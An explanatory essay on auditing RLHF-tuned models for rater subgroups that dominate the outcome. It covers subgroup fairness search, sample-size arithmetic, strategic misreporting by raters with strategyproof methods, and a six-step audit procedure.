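To show that no subgroup controls a tuned model, a developer has to rule out every group that might, including groups nobody thought to record. No test can do this for every possible set of raters. A developer can test groups chosen in advance, but testing small groups takes a lot of data, and passing doesn't rule out control by a group that wasn't tested.

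### Too many groups to check

Comparing men with women takes one test. Ten yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a rater is over 55 or has a degree, define 2¹⁰ = 1,024 full combinations. If a group can be defined by only some of the attributes, as "women with degrees" is, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 groups. A panel of 1,000 raters contains 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of people, a number with 302 digits.

Some sets of raters will always seem to control the outcome, because anyone can look at the votes afterward and pick out the raters who preferred the winning answers every time. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) make the same point about classifiers, which sort people or cases into two categories. Any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassifies. The paper therefore considers only groups that a rule can define from people's attributes.

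Chance alone can also produce a group that seems powerful. If 1,000 raters answer 20 yes-or-no questions by flipping coins, about 70 of them will agree with the majority at least 14 times. On 20 new questions, those 70 will agree with the majority only about half the time. A developer who uses votes to find groups therefore has to test those groups on other votes.

Looking for groups in the votes is still worthwhile because it can reveal ones that nobody recorded. If nobody asked raters about religion, no combination of age, sex and education will reliably identify the religious ones. Sorting raters by how they vote might, if religious raters vote distinctively on enough questions, but it can't find people who never joined the panel.

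### Fair for each attribute, unfair for combinations

A test that checks one attribute at a time can miss a group defined by a combination of attributes, a problem Kearns and colleagues call "fairness gerrymandering." In their example, half of a population is black and half white, and half of each race is male. A classifier accepts only black men and white women. It accepts 50% of each race and gender, so it passes a test on either attribute, but it rejects every black woman and every white man.

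The same thing can happen with raters. Suppose four equally large groups disagree about which answers are best, and the table shows the share of disputed prompts on which the tuned model gives each group's preferred answer.

| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 40 and over | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All ages | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A developer who checks only gender and age will report perfect balance, although half the raters always win and the other half always lose.

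Real data can contain milder versions of this. In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), the same researchers studied four datasets and found that classifiers trained to be fair on single attributes were still substantially unfair to some groups defined by combinations of those attributes. None of the datasets involved RLHF, so the finding doesn't show how common the problem is among raters.

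Kearns and colleagues measure unfairness to a group by multiplying its size by how differently the classifier treats it:

unfairness = group's share of the population × gap between the group's rate and the overall rate

Young women in the table make up 25% of the population and have a gap of 50 percentage points, so their unfairness score is 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125. This measure lets an auditor test many groups at once because it leaves out groups too small to estimate well. But with a limit of 0.025, a group with 2% of the population would pass however the classifier treated it, because its score can't exceed 0.02. A small group that controls every answer could also pass, so an audit for domination needs a separate limit on the gap.

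### Searching for the worst group

If a model treats a group differently, knowing who belongs to the group helps predict how the model will treat them. Kearns and colleagues prove that, conversely, a rule that predicts a classifier's decisions from people's attributes better than chance can be used to find a group that the classifier treats differently. An auditor can therefore use ordinary prediction methods to search for the group treated most differently. For raters, the auditor would try to predict from their attributes which of them get the answers they prefer.

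They tested this on data from 1,994 US communities. One algorithm learned to predict which communities had high rates of violent crime, while another searched for groups of communities with an unusual rate of false alarms. The search used 18 attributes, such as racial make-up and the average income of each racial group. Whenever it found a group above the permitted unfairness, the first algorithm received a penalty and adjusted its predictions. The most accurate classifiers were wrong about 12% of the time and had an unfairness of 0.025. Reducing the unfairness until the search found none raised the error to about 21%. Always predicting low crime would have been wrong 30% of the time.

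However, the search is not guaranteed to find the worst group. Kearns and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always find it, even among simple groups, such as those defined by a list of required attributes. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) extended this result to attributes that follow a bell curve, with groups defined by whether a weighted sum of the attributes exceeds some cutoff. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) proved that the search stays hard when the cutoff is zero, so that every group contains exactly half the population. The proof assumes that a problem underlying some modern cryptography is as hard as experts believe.

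These results concern what happens as the number of attributes grows. With ten yes-or-no attributes, a computer can easily check all 59,049 groups, and the problem is too little data. With hundreds of attributes or continuous scores, a developer has to rely on a search that might miss a dominant group. If the search finds one, anyone can confirm the result, but finding none is much weaker evidence that no group dominates.

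### How many comparisons would it take?

Suppose the members of a group compare the tuned model's answers with those of a model trained only on their own group's votes. If they prefer the second model 55% of the time, the tuned model serves them slightly worse. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from an even split, at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / 0.05² ≈ 780

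independent comparisons from that group. Testing 100 groups at this level would produce about five false alarms if nothing were wrong. The simplest correction (Bonferroni) divides the 5% by 100, which raises 1.96 to 3.48 and the requirement to about 1,860 comparisons per group.

If a group makes up 2% of a proportional panel, collecting enough comparisons from its members takes about 39,000 in total, or 93,000 with the correction. Testing all 1,024 combinations of ten attributes would take about 2,400 comparisons from each combination, or 2.5 million in total if the groups were equally large. Recruiting extra members of small groups for the audit greatly reduces these totals. The audit panel doesn't have to be proportional, because it is used to measure each group, not to train the model.

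The numbers are higher when people rate repeatedly, because two votes from one person carry less information than votes from two people. If each person makes m comparisons and the correlation between them is ρ, the requirement grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 65 comparisons per person, roughly the average in Community Alignment, and an assumed correlation of 0.05, the factor is 4.2. A 2% group would have to supply about 3,300 comparisons, or 7,800 with the correction for testing 100 groups. Community Alignment's 3,603 raters would include about 72 members of such a group, who would supply about 4,700 comparisons. Community Alignment is one of the largest public datasets, and it could test one group of this size but not 100.

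Those calculations are for detecting a problem. Failing to detect one doesn't show that there isn't one, since a small study can miss a large effect. If 100 comparisons give a result of 50%, the true figure could easily be 58%. If one group's true figure is 50%, the developer needs about 610 comparisons for an 80% chance of showing that it is below 55%. For an 80% chance of showing this for all of 100 such groups, the developer needs about 2,000 comparisons from each.

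### What can one strategic rater do?

All of this measures what happens when people vote as they have so far. A group that doesn't dominate today might be able to if its members lied. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who care about the final policy and misreport their preferences. A method is strategyproof if no rater can do better by lying than by answering honestly, whatever the others do.

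Two existing methods let a rater gain by misreporting her preferences. One fits a separate reward to each rater and chooses the policy with the highest total. In one example, two raters judge answers on two traits, say warmth and detail. The first rater values only warmth and the second only detail. Answer A has 0.5 of each trait, while B has 0.75 of warmth and no detail. If both raters are honest, A wins with a total of 1 against 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike detail as much as she likes warmth, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins, which raises her real utility from 0.5 to 0.75. A similar lie works against the other method, max-min, which chooses the policy that is best for the worst-off rater, because the lie makes her look like the worst-off rater under A.

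In the worst case, a single strategic rater can destroy almost all the value of the policy. Suppose everyone else wants one answer, and she slightly prefers another that also scores high on a trait nobody values. If she claims to care intensely about that trait, her preferred answer wins, even though it is nearly worthless to everyone.

Whether one rater can control the outcome depends on how strongly she can claim to feel. For her to offset 100 other raters, each of them would have to care only a hundredth as much as she claims to, so they would choose their own favourite barely more than half the time. It also depends on the developer fitting a separate reward to each rater. If the developer instead pools the votes of 1,000 raters who do equal work, one rater can shift the result for a pair of answers by at most 0.1 percentage points, which matters only in a near-tie. A coordinated group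 with 10% of the raters could shift it by up to 10 points, so organised groups are a bigger worry in pooled RLHF than individual raters who lie.

### The price of making lies useless

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. With three or more options, a voting rule that nobody can manipulate must either let one fixed person decide or consider only two options. If such a rule uses chance, it must be a lottery over rules of these two kinds.

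Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite answer, which they value at 1. They all value the same compromise at 0.99 and every other answer at 0. Choosing the compromise gives an average utility of 0.99. Letting any one rater decide gives 0.1, because the other nine place no value on that rater's favourite. Considering only two answers fixed in advance hardly helps, because when there are many possible answers, those two will rarely include the compromise.

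The loss is smaller when the model only ever chooses between two options. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* assumes that the model makes many such choices and that a person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features. It shows that a strategyproof method works like a menu. Other people's reports determine which model behaviours are available to a rater, and she gets the one that is best according to her own report, so lying cannot get her a better one. A majority vote on each choice meets this condition because it counts only which option she prefers, so exaggerating has no effect. Random dictatorship also meets it.

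Strategyproofness doesn't prevent domination, because under majority voting a bloc with 51% of the raters can win every choice by voting honestly. Random dictatorship gives each group its share but misses compromises.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It fits a set of weights on traits such as detail to each rater, then takes the median of each weight across raters. Suppose three raters give detail the weights −1, 0.2 and 1. If the third rater exaggerates to 10, the average rises from 0.07 to 3.07, but the median stays at 0.2. Because the fitted weights are uncertain, the method chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible medians. The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each rater makes.

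The guarantee assumes that the model can adjust every trait independently, for example by adding detail without making an answer longer. The bound on lost utility contains a term proportional to k/√n, where k is the number of raters and n is the number of comparisons each rater makes. With ten times as many raters, each has to make 100 times as many comparisons to keep that term constant.

The median can also fail to reflect a minority's strong preferences. If 60% of raters give brevity a weight of 1 and 40% give it −2, the average is −0.2 but the median is 1, so the model writes short answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues claim that the median approaches the average as the number of raters grows. That is true if preferences are spread symmetrically, but in this example, adding more raters in the same proportions would change neither the median nor the average.

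### An audit in six steps

No single test covers both honest and strategic control, so an audit has to combine several tests. Their order matters because early choices determine what later results mean.

1. **Fix the definition and the threshold before looking at any results.** A developer could decide, for example, that a group dominates if the model gives its preferred answer at least 10 percentage points more often than the group's share of the population, on prompts where most other people rank that answer last. The last condition spares groups that merely hold the compromise view. The developer must also say whether a majority that always wins counts as dominating, because under this definition it would. Suppose a dominated model has a 20% chance of passing any one test by luck. If the developer tries ten independent definitions, it has an 89% chance of passing at least one. Fixing the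 definition rules out this kind of selection, but doesn't make the definition a good one.

2. **Record who cast each vote, repeat some questions and have different groups judge the same pairs.** Without overlapping pairs, a difference between groups may only be a difference between the prompts they saw. The developer also needs repeats, which Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, to separate noise from stable disagreement. The developer should also keep the votes of people who failed screening, so that an auditor can check whether screening removed a minority. Good records make the later tests possible, but prove nothing about domination.

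3. **Name the family of subgroups.** All groups defined by up to three of ten yes-or-no attributes would make 1,160. The developer can add groups found by sorting raters on half of the questions, then test them on the other half. To check the search itself, the developer can plant a dominating group in a copy of the data and see whether the search finds it. If an exhaustive check finds no violation, the result covers the whole family, within the limits of the data. After a partial search, it covers only the groups examined, plus some assurance that the search would have caught a group like the planted one.

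4. **Test the reward, then the tuned policy.** Removal, influence functions or Shapley values can measure each group's effect on the reward. A pass there shows that no tested group moved the scores more than the threshold allows. Because tuning can magnify a tiny lead, new people from each group also have to judge the tuned model's answers, without knowing which model wrote them. A pass on the policy is the strongest evidence in the audit, but only for prompts like those tested. If a group controls the answers to one prompt in 10,000, such as those with a trigger phrase, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of missing it.

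5. **Simulate misreporting.** For each group, the developer rewrites its votes according to some strategy, retrains the model and checks whether the group does better by its real preferences. The strategies should include ranking the strongest rival last and pretending to dislike traits that other groups value. Groups should also try lying together. A pass shows that none of these strategies worked. Only a proof covers every lie, such as the limit that Kim and colleagues derive for their rule, and such proofs rest on assumptions about how people vote. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that raters have a reason to be strategic once they understand how the developer combines their votes. The simulation should therefore assume that they know the rule, even if the developer keeps it secret.

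6. **Report confidence bounds for every group.** A group passes if its whole interval lies below the threshold, fails if the whole interval lies above it, and otherwise gets no verdict. Suppose the threshold is 55% and a group's result is 52% from 400 comparisons. The margin of error is about 5 points, or 9 with a correction for 100 groups, so the result is inconclusive. If every interval lies below the threshold, the developer can say with the stated confidence that no group in the family dominates on the tested prompts.

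The bounds in the last step should hold for all groups at once. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) gives a method that repeatedly resamples the data to measure how much the estimates for all groups vary together. The method suits overlapping groups, such as women and women over 55, and can handle infinitely many groups. The paper applies it to 58 combinations of race, gender and age in data on COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend.

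*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) recommends confidence intervals over single estimates and warns that extremely small subgroups add statistical uncertainty. An auditor should list such groups as untested instead of counting them as passes. Otherwise, a developer could pass the audit more easily by collecting less data about minorities.

Ali and colleagues, Min and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues each carried out part of such an audit, but none searched combinations of rater attributes for a group that dominates. Outsiders could run some of the steps on the Community Alignment dataset, but to audit a commercial chatbot they would need the developer's records of raters' votes and the ability to retrain the model.
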